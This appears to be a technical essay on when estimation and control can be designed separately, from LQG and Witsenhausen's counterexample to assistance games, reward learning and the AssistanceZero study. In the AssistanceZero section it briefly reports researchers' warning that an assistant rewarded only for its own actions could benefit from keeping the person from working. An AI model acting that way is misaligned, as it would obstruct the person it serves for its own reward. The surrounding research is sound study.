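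In Corva's example, the noise variance at position x is R = 1 + x². The agent's estimate is 0 with variance 1, and the random disturbance adds another 1, so the variance before the next reading is 2 whatever the agent does. If the agent stays at 0, the noise variance is 1, the Kalman filter moves its estimate 2/3 of the way towards the reading, and the reading provides ½·ln 3, or about 0.55 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the agent moves to 2, the noise variance is 5, the fraction drops to 2/7, and the reading provides ½·ln(7/5), or about 0.17 nats. If the noise variance were constant, both actions would be equally informative.

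An engineer can no longer calculate the filter's gains before switching the machine on, because the gains depend on where the controller takes the state. This creates no conflict if the target is 0, since moving towards 0 also improves the readings. If the target is 2, the agent has to choose between being at its target and knowing its state accurately. Readings at 2 are noisier but still unbiased, so this differs from cases in which an agent's actions distort the evidence.

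The figures come from an approximate filter, which uses the noise level at the predicted state. The exact belief is not Gaussian when the noise depends on the state, and Corva leaves open whether the exact variance has a dual effect in Bar-Shalom and Tse's sense. The amount of information an action yields can also be a poor guide to what the agent learns. With two sensors, an action may make one more precise and the other noisier, so that the agent learns different things but the total in nats stays the same.

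### How much certainty equivalence loses

An engineer who accepts all this might still use certainty equivalence if it performs nearly as well as the alternatives. Early evidence on this was mixed. In 1976 Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a two-period problem in which the strength of the input was uncertain, much like a heater of unknown power. They compared several controllers in seven cases, with 10,000 runs for each input they tried. The certainty-equivalent controller's loss was between 5 and 37 per cent higher than the best controller's.

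Much of that loss came from a lack of caution rather than a lack of probing. Bar-Shalom and Tse use "caution" to mean holding back when the effect of an action is uncertain. If a heater's strength is uncertain, for example, a large setting makes the resulting temperature uncertain too, so a good controller chooses a smaller one. In one case, the certainty-equivalent input was 5.30, with a cost of 17.18, while the best input was 2.46, with a cost of 12.50. A controller that allowed for its current uncertainty, but planned as if no more readings would arrive, chose 2.69 and had a cost of 12.53, so caution alone recovered almost the whole loss.

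Caution did not help when the average strength was zero, as with the heater that may be connected backwards. The certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers both chose an input of 0, with a loss of 24.10. The best input was 1.67, with a loss of 17.60. With an input of 0, neither controller could learn the strength by accident, and only a deliberate probe could do better.

More recent theory gives stronger support for certainty equivalence, at least once an agent has learned a fair amount. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies linear systems whose dynamics the designer must estimate from data. The designer computes the controller that would be best if the estimated model were true and runs it on the real system. If the error in the model is at most ε, the extra loss is at most a constant times ε², so halving ε cuts this bound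 to a quarter.

A small mistake in the thermostat's gain does very little harm because the loss curve is almost flat near the best gain. Suppose the thermometer is exact, the penalty on control and the variance of the draughts are both 1, and the thermostat assumes that a setting of one degree adds one degree. If the setting actually adds 1.1 degrees, the average loss per hour is 0.0023 above the lowest achievable. If it adds 1.2 degrees, the excess is 0.0090, about four times as much.

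The result requires known quadratic costs, with a positive penalty on every departure and every input. It must also be possible to steer the system from any state to any other, although a different version of the bound needs only that some controller can stabilise it. Most importantly, the model error must be small. If the heater is more than 3.24 times as strong as in the thermostat's model, each correction overshoots by more than the original departure, and the temperature swings grow without limit. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier controller designed to withstand modelling errors. That controller's bound shrinks only in proportion to ε, but it applies at larger errors, where certainty equivalence may fail to stabilise the system.

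Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, show that an agent can collect the data needed to make the error small while it controls the system, using simple random probing. At each step it takes the certainty-equivalent action for its current model plus some random noise, and it re-estimates the model from time to time.

Without the noise, the agent may be unable to tell different systems apart. For example, suppose one house holds its temperature and has a heater of strength 1. In another, 31 per cent of any departure fades by itself each hour, and the heater is half as strong. If the thermostat always corrects 0.618 of the departure, then 0.382 of it remains an hour later in both houses, apart from the effect of the draught. The readings look the same however long the thermostat runs, but the best gain is 0.618 in the first house and 0.38 in the second.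 Random variation in the settings reveals the difference because it shows how the room responds to heat that does not depend on the temperature.

More noise makes the model more accurate but also adds to the loss. Leaving out constants, noise of variance σ² adds about σ² to the loss per step, or T·σ² over T steps. The squared error in the model shrinks roughly as 1/(σ²·T). Since the loss per step from model error is proportional to the squared error, the total loss from model error is about 1/σ². The sum of the two losses is smallest when σ² is 1/√T, and it then grows in proportion to √T. The average regret per step therefore falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no method can improve on √T growth by more than logarithmic factors for all systems of this kind.

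Their guarantee requires fixed linear dynamics, Gaussian disturbances, exact observation of the state, a known quadratic cost and a system that some linear controller can stabilise. An agent that has to learn its goal does not meet these conditions, and having to learn the goal can also give its actions a dual effect. Random exploration also works less well in some reinforcement learning problems with discrete states, where the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of steps the agent has to plan ahead.

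Methods with optimal growth can still differ greatly on a particular task. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives examples in which experiments chosen for the task do arbitrarily better than exploring evenly in all directions. It also proves that, for a broad class of problems, certainty equivalence is an optimal way to turn the data into a decision after sufficiently varied exploration. In those problems, an engineer can separate acting on the estimates from collecting the data, but needs to know the goal to decide which data are worth collecting.

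## Nonlinear systems, non-Gaussian noise, other costs and divided information

The separation theorem assumes linear dynamics and sensors, a quadratic cost, an exact model, and a single controller that remembers every reading. A thermostat that has to learn how its heater works falls outside the theorem because it lacks an exact model. What an engineer loses depends on which assumption fails. Many lists of conditions also include Gaussian noise, but it matters much less than the others.

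### Nonlinear sensors and dynamics

The proof for the thermostat subtracted the heat already added from each reading. Suppose instead that a faulty display shows the square of the room's departure from the target, plus noise. Let x̃ again be the departure the room would have had with the machine off, and U the heat added so far. The reading is then

(x̃ + U)² + v = x̃² + 2U·x̃ + U² + v

The thermostat can subtract U², but the middle term depends on both the heat and the unknown being estimated. If U = 0, a room two degrees too warm and a room two degrees too cold both give readings near 4. If U = 5, they give readings near 49 and 9. Adding heat shows which side of the target the room was on, so the action has a dual effect.

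Nonlinear dynamics can have the same consequence even with a linear sensor. If x′ = x² + u, overestimating x by 0.1 makes the prediction of x′ too high by 0.05 when x is 0.2, and by 0.61 when x is 3. A controller that keeps the state small therefore also keeps its estimates accurate.

Stability is at risk too, because the guarantee that a stabilising controller and a converging estimator form a stable whole covers only linear systems. Imagine a tank in which a chemical reaction produces heat, so that

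x′ = θ·x² + u

where x is the tank's departure from its target temperature and θ is an unknown constant. A controller that knew θ would choose u = −θ·x² and reach the target within an hour from any starting point. Suppose a separate sensor feeds an estimator whose error in θ halves every hour, whatever the controller does. When the controller uses the estimate, the next departure is e·x², where e is the current error.

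Let e start at 1. If the tank starts with a departure of 1, the departure over the next three hours is 1, 0.5 and 0.06, and the tank settles. If it starts with a departure of 3, the departure grows to 9, 40.5 and 410, even though the estimate of θ keeps improving. The outcome depends on the product e·x, which becomes (e·x)²/2 an hour later, so it shrinks if it starts below 2 and grows if it starts above 2. An estimator that cut its error a hundredfold each hour would make the tank settle from 3 as well, so the engineers need a condition that links the estimator's speed to the temperatures the controller will encounter. If the unknown were a constant draught instead of a multiplier of x², the next departure would be e, and any estimator whose error went to zero would be enough.

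### What non-Gaussian noise changes

The proof for the thermostat did not need Gaussian noise, although *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, like many accounts, lists it among the principle's assumptions. If the noise has a finite variance and the other properties the proof assumed, the best action is still −k·x̂, with the same gain k, as long as x̂ is the true mean of the belief.

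The engineer loses the Kalman filter's simple formula for x̂. Suppose that at the start of the last hour the room is exactly on target with probability 0.9, and 5 degrees too cold with probability 0.1 because somebody opened a window. The thermometer's error is Gaussian with variance 1, and r = 1, so the thermostat should add half of the estimated shortfall. The best linear filter uses only the mean and variance of this distribution, −0.5 and 2.25.

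| Reading (departure from target) | True mean of the belief | Best linear estimate | Heat added using the true mean | Heat added using the linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.0003 | −0.85 | 0.0002 | 0.42 |
| −2.5 | −0.5 | −1.88 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| −4 | −4.98 | −2.92 | 2.49 | 1.46 |

When the estimate is the true mean, a reading of −1 counts as thermometer error and a reading of −4 as an open window. The linear filter has to use one compromise weight for both readings, and its average squared error is 0.69, compared with 0.07 for the true mean.

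The engineer also can no longer tabulate the filter's accuracy in advance. The variance of the belief is 0.12 after a reading of −4 and 2.25 after a reading of −2.5. But the difference comes from the readings, not the heater. The two-house argument still applies, so no heater setting changes the average error, and there is no reason to probe.

Georgiou and Lindquist prove the continuous-time version for a broad class of noise that includes sudden jumps. In one example, a quantity jumps up or down by 1 at a random moment, and the controller has to keep it near zero using noisy readings. The gain comes from the same equation as in the Gaussian case, but the estimate requires a nonlinear filter with three coupled equations. The theorem assumes that the feedback loop is well-posed in their strict sense, and they could not prove that this holds for the example.

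### When the cost changes the estimate

Minimising an average cost treats one terrible day as no worse than several mediocre days with the same total. Someone who minds terrible days more can minimise

E[exp(θ·G)]

where G is the total cost and a positive θ expresses aversion to risk. For small θ this is close to minimising the mean of G plus θ/2 times its variance. Jacobson studied this criterion in 1973 for a state the controller can see. Whittle (1981) extended it to hidden states and showed that modified versions of certainty equivalence and the separation theorem still hold. The best controller is linear, and a version of the Kalman filter supplies its estimate. However, as *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* points out, this filter depends on the cost function.

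The thermostat's last hour shows how that happens. Let its belief about the temperature be a bell curve with mean −2 and variance 1, and let

G = x² + u² + (x + u)²

The first term is the discomfort of the present temperature, which the thermostat can no longer change. Under the ordinary criterion that term drops out, and the best action is to add one degree. The exponential turns the sum into a product:

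exp(θ·x²) · exp(θ·(u² + (x + u)²))

The first factor still doesn't contain u, but it now multiplies the second. It gives more weight to temperatures at which the cost is already large, because any further cost would add to it. Multiplying the belief by this factor produces another bell curve, with mean −2.67 and variance 1.33 when θ = 1/8. If the household didn't mind the present discomfort, the mean would have stayed at −2. So the filter's output depends on what the household wants, even when the reading is the same.

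The costs still to come shift the estimate further. Whittle's method, which *iRiSC* (2021) extends to nonlinear systems, replaces the average of an exponential of a quadratic with an optimisation. Each possible temperature gets a "stress", which is its cost minus a penalty for being improbable:

x² + u² + (x + u)² − (x + 2)²/(2θ)

The thermostat finds the temperature with the highest stress and the best action against it, here x = −3.2 and u = 1.6. It still adds half of what is missing, but it applies this rule to a room 3.2 degrees too cold. If the penalty on control triples, the temperature it should act on changes to −3.56. In the LQG problem, raising the penalty changed only the controller's gain.

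Risk aversion also has an upper limit in this problem. The average in this example is finite only if θ times the variance of the belief is below 1/4. At θ = 1/4 every action has an infinite expected cost, so the criterion can't rank them. A household with a better thermometer can therefore use a larger θ, which is another link between the goal and the estimator.

The better description of the room is still −2, so a display on the wall should show that rather than −3.2. The undistorted belief state also remains sufficient for choosing actions, provided that it covers the cost incurred so far, which the thermostat can't observe directly. But an engineer who wants the filter to pass on a single number, as in the LQG problem, has to build the cost into the filter. Hansen and Sargent's distrustful decision maker is mathematically equivalent, because he forecasts with probabilities deliberately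 tilted against himself.

Other ways of limiting risk don't have this effect on the estimator. In *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021), the controller has to keep risk below a limit, but the ordinary mean-square estimator is still the right one, so an engineer can design it without knowing the cost. The engineer does need to know the estimator to design the controller, because the controller's gain and a constant offset depend on the noise and on the estimation process.

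### Two robust halves and a fragile whole

The separation theorem gives the best design when the model is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that the design will work if the model is slightly wrong. One measure of tolerance for such errors is the gain margin, which is how far an actuator's strength can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. By 1977 control theorists knew that, under standard conditions, the best controller for a fully visible state keeps the system stable if the actuator is half as strong as expected, or any number of times stronger. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

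The example has two states in continuous time:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Both states grow if nobody controls them. The same disturbance w, of intensity s, enters both equations, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra. The best controller applies u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the best filter corrects both estimates at a rate d times the gap between the reading and its prediction, where

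f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s)

Now suppose the real actuator multiplies u by m, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f·d)

With q = s = 1, both f and d are about 4.24, so the limit is 1.056, and an actuator 6 per cent stronger than its label makes the system unstable. *doyle counterexample* gives the full stable range as 0.92 to 1.06. With the state fully visible, the same controller gain keeps the system stable at any actuator strength above 0.47 times the labelled value. Similarly, if the actuator is as labelled, the filter's errors still die out even with all its corrections multiplied by any factor above 0.47.

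The two halves become fragile together because the filter has to subtract the effect of the controller's actions. If the actuator is mislabelled, the filter subtracts the wrong amount, and part of every action appears as an estimation error. The controller responds to that error with another action, which the filter also subtracts incorrectly. A larger f makes the actions larger, and a larger d makes the filter respond more strongly to the resulting error.

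The controller's designer chooses f from q alone, and the filter's designer chooses d from s alone, so neither sees the product f·d, which determines the tolerance. As q and s grow, the tolerance shrinks towards zero. With f = d = 10,000, which requires q and s of about 100 million, extra actuator strength of one part in a million far exceeds the tolerance.

Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design separately, and suggested improving them by designing the filter for fictitious noise. The figures in *doyle counterexample* show how well this can work when the filter assumes that the disturbance enters through the actuator. The upper limit on m rises from 1.08 at an assumed intensity of 1 to 6.05 at a million and 167 at a million million. This filter is no longer the best one for the real noise. Its designer has given up some accuracy to account for how the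 filter and the controller behave together, which separate design ignores.

### Two controllers who know different things

All the examples so far had one controller with a complete memory. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen kept linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but used two controllers that can't share information. The system starts at x₀, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and moves the system to x₁, at a cost of k²(x₁ − x₀)². The second observes only x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and can subtract any amount from x₁ at no cost. The final cost is the square of what remains.

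The usual test case is k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so moving the system costs the first controller 0.04 times the squared distance. If the second controller knew x₀ and the first controller's rule, the total cost would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could subtract x₀. Without that knowledge, if the first controller does nothing, the second faces an ordinary estimation problem and the cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If the first controller removes all of x₀, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

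*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves that the best linear rules cost exactly 1 − k², or 0.96. In one such pair of rules, the first controller multiplies x₀ by 0.9583, which costs 0.0017 in effort and leaves x₁ with a variance of 22.96. The second controller's error then costs 22.96/23.96, or 0.9583, for a total of 0.96. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) lists 0.961852 as the best linear cost, but that can't be right, since having the first controller do nothing is a linear rule and costs less.

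In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the system to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to distinguish two positions ten units apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never makes it confuse them. Suppose x₀ = 7 and the noise is +1. Under the two-level rule, the first controller moves the system to 5, and the second reads 6, infers 5 and subtracts 5, leaving zero, so the total cost is 0.16. Under the linear rule, the first moves it to 6.71, and the second reads 7.71 and subtracts 7.39, so the total cost is 0.46. The first controller's action in the two-level rule is partly a signal to the second, much as people may act partly to show a machine what they want.

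The average size of x₀ is 5·√(2/π), or 3.989, so the average squared distance moved is 25 − 2 × 5 × 3.989 + 25 = 10.11, and the effort term is 0.4042. Zhu and Başar compute that the best two-level rule, with levels near ±4, lowers the total to about 0.3648. More levels lower it further because the first controller doesn't have to move the system as far.

| Rule | Cost of the first controller's effort | Cost of what remains | Total |
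|---|---|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rules | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Two levels, at ±5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Four steps on each side of zero | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

The four-step figures come from *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012). Its rule allows some confusion between neighbouring levels so that it can use much less effort. Tseng reached a cost of 0.166897 in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* and described the result as very close to the best-known controller. The best rules found have about a sixth of the cost of the best linear ones, but nobody has proved what the minimum is.

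Two engineers who each optimise one half could easily miss this. If the second controller multiplies its reading by 0.9583, the first controller's best response is to multiply x₀ by 0.9583, and vice versa. Neither engineer can improve the system alone, even with a nonlinear rule, so the cost stays at 0.96. To reach the available 0.167, they have to agree on a code. Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that, as k and σ vary, the ratio of the best linear rules' cost to that of rules with discrete levels has no upper limit.

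Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal however heavily effort is weighted. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k reaches a threshold, which is about 1.98 when σ = 5. Effort would have to be weighted roughly a hundred times as heavily as in the test case before signalling stopped being worthwhile. Lu and Li also prove that below the threshold no rule made of finitely many straight pieces is exactly optimal, so even the best rules in the table are approximations.

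Zhu and Başar added a controller between the other two. The added controller sees a noisy version of what the first has done and has to pass the signal on. They restricted the first two controllers to linear rules and looked for the best way to divide the work among all three. At σ² = 25, the best arrangement they found is a relay with a total cost of 0.901, in which the first two controllers both make substantial adjustments. If σ² falls below about 21.9, it is better for the first controller to do nearly everything, and if it rises above about 28.2, it is better to leave nearly everything to the last. Both switches are abrupt, so a small change in the problem can require all three controllers to change their rules together.

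## Learning the goal while acting on it

Once an agent that treats its goal as part of the hidden state has finished learning about that goal, it can estimate what people want and pass the estimate to a planner without losing anything. While it is still learning, whether separating estimation from planning loses anything depends on the form of the reward and on whether the agent's actions affect what it learns.

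### One averaged reward function

Write θ for the goal, b(θ) for the probability the agent assigns to it, and R(s, a; θ) for the reward that θ gives to action a in state s. Suppose the agent will learn nothing more about θ. Under any policy, each history h of states and actions then has a probability P(h) that is the same for every goal, because nothing that happens depends on θ. The expected return is

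Σ b(θ) · Σ P(h) · (total of R(s, a; θ) along h)

where the first sum runs over goals and the second over histories. The order of the sums doesn't matter, so we can average over goals first:

Σ P(h) · (total of R̄(s, a) along h), with R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

This is the return under a single known reward function, R̄, so the best policy for R̄ is also the best policy for the uncertain agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove a version of this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a robot that has finished learning from a person and now works alone. Their proof extends an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir.

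In this case, goal specification and goal pursuit can be designed completely separately. One team can work out R̄ from evidence about what people want, and a second team can build an agent to maximise it, needing only R̄ from the first.

The first team has to average the rewards rather than the goals. The thermostat's household is equally likely to prefer 19 or 22 degrees. If the reward is the negative of the squared distance from the preferred temperature, the average reward at temperature T is −(T − 20.5)² − 2.25, so the thermostat should aim for 20.5, which is also the average goal. But if the household is comfortable only within half a degree of its preference, and the reward is 1 when it is comfortable and 0 otherwise, then 20.5 gives a reward of 0 under either goal, while 19 and 22 each give an average reward of 0.5.

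Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the average θ, which works when the reward is linear in θ, as in their main example. There, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and a robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If the robot's belief about θ has an average of 1/6, it should make 90 staples, because they are worth 75 on average and 50 of each item would be worth 50.

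An agent can also be useful before it is sure of the goal. Many systems that share control with a person wait to help until they have predicted the person's goal with high confidence. A thermostat built that way would leave a 15-degree room cold until it had determined whether the household wanted 19 or 22, although both goals require heating.

### When the agent will learn more

Suppose the household gives occasional hints about its preferred temperature, whatever the thermostat does. If discomfort is a squared distance and each hint is the preferred temperature plus independent noise, then the preference is another hidden variable in an LQG problem. The separation theorem applies, so the thermostat loses nothing by acting on its current estimates of the temperature and the preference. In this case, one part of the machine can keep learning the goal while another acts on the latest estimate,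 and engineers can design the two parts separately.

The result can fail when the preferred temperature is known but the price of heat, r, is not. Because r multiplies the square of the action, the cost is no longer quadratic in the unknowns and the action together. Let r be 1 or 5 with equal probability, with two hours left. If no more information will arrive, the thermostat should act as if r were 3 and correct 0.368 of the departure in the first hour. If the price will be revealed before the second hour, whatever the thermostat does, it should correct only 0.357, because heat may turn out to be cheap later.

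Larger losses occur when an early choice is hard to undo. For example, an assistant might have to buy a train ticket for a user who is equally likely to be going to either of two cities. The right ticket is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A flexible ticket valid for both cities is worth only 0.2 because it is expensive. Buying either ordinary ticket has an average value of 0, so an agent that maximises R̄ buys the flexible one. But if the user is certain to mention the city this afternoon, and tickets will still be available, the agent should wait and earn 1.

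Next, suppose the user won't mention the city but the assistant can ask, which lowers the reward by 0.1 because it interrupts the user. Under R̄, asking only lowers the reward, because R̄ reflects the agent's present uncertainty and doesn't change with the answer. The average-reward agent therefore still buys the flexible ticket for 0.2. An agent that plans its learning and its actions together asks first and then buys the right ticket, for a total reward of 0.9. In control theory, the question is said to have a dual effect because it changes the agent's uncertainty as well as its reward.

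The two agents can also disagree when one city is more likely. At a probability of 0.8, the average-reward agent buys the ticket to that city for an expected reward of 0.6, while asking would still earn 0.9. Guessing becomes better than asking only when the probability exceeds 0.95. If the user answers wrongly with probability ε and the cities are equally likely, asking earns 0.9 − 2ε on average, which is better than the flexible ticket as long as ε is below 0.35. All of this assumes that the assistant can't influence the user's answer.

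### Assistance games

Asking is one of many ways a person and a machine can exchange information about a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a general model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually known as an assistance game. The two players are a human and a robot. At the start, a goal θ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. At every step, both players observe the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, R, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

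In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes someone's behaviour, assumes that it is close to optimal, and works out which reward function would explain it. If a robot adopted the inferred reward as its own, then after watching people drink coffee in the morning it would try to get coffee for itself rather than for them. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is fixed from the start as the human's reward, and the robot uses what it learns about θ, the parameters of that reward, to decide how to serve that objective.

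Witsenhausen's problem shows how hard it can be to coordinate two decision makers who know different things. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Suppose a hypothetical coordinator sees everything the robot sees. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule listing what to do for each possible θ. The coordinator then faces a single-agent problem in which θ is part of the hidden state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this construction to prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state of the world, the robot's belief about θ and, for the human, θ itself.

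However, the number of rules the coordinator can choose from grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. With ten human actions and six possible goals, there are a million rules at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information, though planning over all possible beliefs still takes a lot of computation. The construction also requires both players to follow a plan they agreed on beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to do that. A more practical approach is to fix a model of how people behave and look for the robot's best response to it.

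### What learning the reward first gives up

The retrospective *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* recalls that alignment researchers once thought about inferring a reward function from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximise it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards is a special case of an assistance game, in which all communication happens before the robot does anything else. An agent that solves the full game can still choose to communicate first, so the restriction never helps an ideal planner, and it can hurt in several ways.

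An agent that has to ask its questions up front doesn't yet know which answers will matter. Suppose the user's plans change daily but the assistant needs a ticket on only one day in ten. Asking every morning adds an average of 0.1 a day in value but also reduces the value by 0.1 a day, for a net of zero. Never asking and buying flexible tickets nets 0.02 a day. Asking only when a ticket is needed nets 0.09 a day.

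A two-phase robot also can't start on the parts of a task that don't depend on what it still has to learn about the goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a robot has to bake a pie while the person who will eat it is out. A joint planner makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she comes home. A two-phase robot has to wait for her before it starts, or guess the filling.

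Finally, people reveal a lot about their goals while working alongside a machine, by starting a task a certain way or by undoing what the machine did. In the two-phase plan, this evidence comes too late to use. A designer could recover some of what is lost by repeating the two phases and updating the reward model between rounds. But within each round the agent would still plan as if it had nothing more to learn, so it wouldn't ask the person before buying a ticket.

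### Why a good teacher does not act like an expert

The human in an assistance game also has a reason to behave differently. In the paperclip example, suppose the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches, and the robot then makes its own batch. An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she values more, and one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

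When θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, her output is worth only 1, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, which is the range Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give for the optimal pair of policies.

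In this example, teaching matters only for people with nearly balanced preferences. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total from 69 to 69.27. A robot that already knew the person's preferences would reach 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of the small loss from not knowing them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns from a demonstration which parts of a map are valuable. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstration visits several good areas on the way. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. The robot still assumed that the demonstrator was acting roughly optimally for her own benefit, and it would have done even better if it had assumed that she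 was teaching.

### The inference ceiling

A block-building example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows most clearly how much a robot can lose by assuming that people act as if they were alone. A person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

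Let b be the robot's prior probability that the person wants the wide shape. The robot assumes that she places blocks perfectly for her own goal and chooses at random between equally good moves. Someone who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If the robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b·1 / (b·1 + (1 − b)·½) = 2b/(1 + b)

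With b = 0.2, the probability rises only to 1/3. Assuming a more rational person doesn't raise it further, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. The move fits both goals, and the robot has no reason to think that someone who wanted the tall shape would have avoided it.

The robot adds a second side block only if this probability exceeds one half, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is lower, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. If she places a block at the side, the robot completes the tall shape by putting the last block on top. If she places a block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that nothing the person can do will correct it.

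A robot that expects the person to teach it reasons one step further. Someone who wants the tall shape would place her block on top, because that move removes all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. This inference raises the probability of the wide shape from any b above zero to 1, and the person can obtain either shape. Signalling also involves no loss, since the person had to place one of those blocks anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and no signal involves a loss, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies. Computing the pair takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

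The jump to 1 requires a perfectly rational person. In the model, the odds that a person chooses the better of two options are e^(β·d), where d is how much better it is and β is the person's precision. At β = 3, a person picks an option that is better by 1 about 95 per cent of the time. With b = 0.2 and the settings used in most of the paper's plots, a β of about 3 is enough for a side block to push the robot's belief above one half. With b = 0.01, β must be about 270. When the robot is already nearly sure of the tall shape, someone who wants that shape gains almost nothing by signalling it, so only an extremely careful person would bother. The robot can therefore conclude little from the absence of a signal.

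### AssistanceZero

Most early work on assistance games used a handful of goals on small grids. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in the style of Minecraft. A person has a house in mind, and an assistant that can't see the plan helps build it in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. There are more than 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, although only a few of the actions are valid at any moment. The two players share a reward of +1 for every correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for every incorrect one.

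Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it receives. PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, but it learned almost nothing about helping with an unknown one. Early in training, the blocks an assistant places are usually wrong and lose points, so PPO's assistants learned to do very little. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this variant is no longer an assistance game and might be dangerous, because the assistant could benefit from keeping the person from working.

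Their own algorithm uses a neural network with four outputs. One proposes actions and another estimates the remaining reward, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. The other two predict the hidden plan and the person's next action. A search procedure uses the predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action, and the network then learns from the results of the search. The plan predictor learns separately, by comparing its predictions with the actual houses, so its training signal doesn't include the noise in the rewards.

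Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on 1,000 episodes with houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
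| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With the search switched off after training, AssistanceZero still built 27.3 per cent, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

The standard PPO assistant and AssistanceZero pursue the same joint objective, so comparing them does not show that joint design beats separate design. AssistanceZero does better because it separates prediction from action within that objective, which belief-state sufficiency allows. Its planner receives a whole distribution over houses, and because the predictions depend on the history, a simulated future can include what the assistant would learn along the way. A two-phase system would instead fix the plan before placing any blocks.

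In a user study, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper and with an assistant trained to imitate that helper. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the participant removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full two-phase system that learns a reward from feedback and then optimises it, because they saw no easy way to apply one to the game.

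### Training the estimator and the controller together

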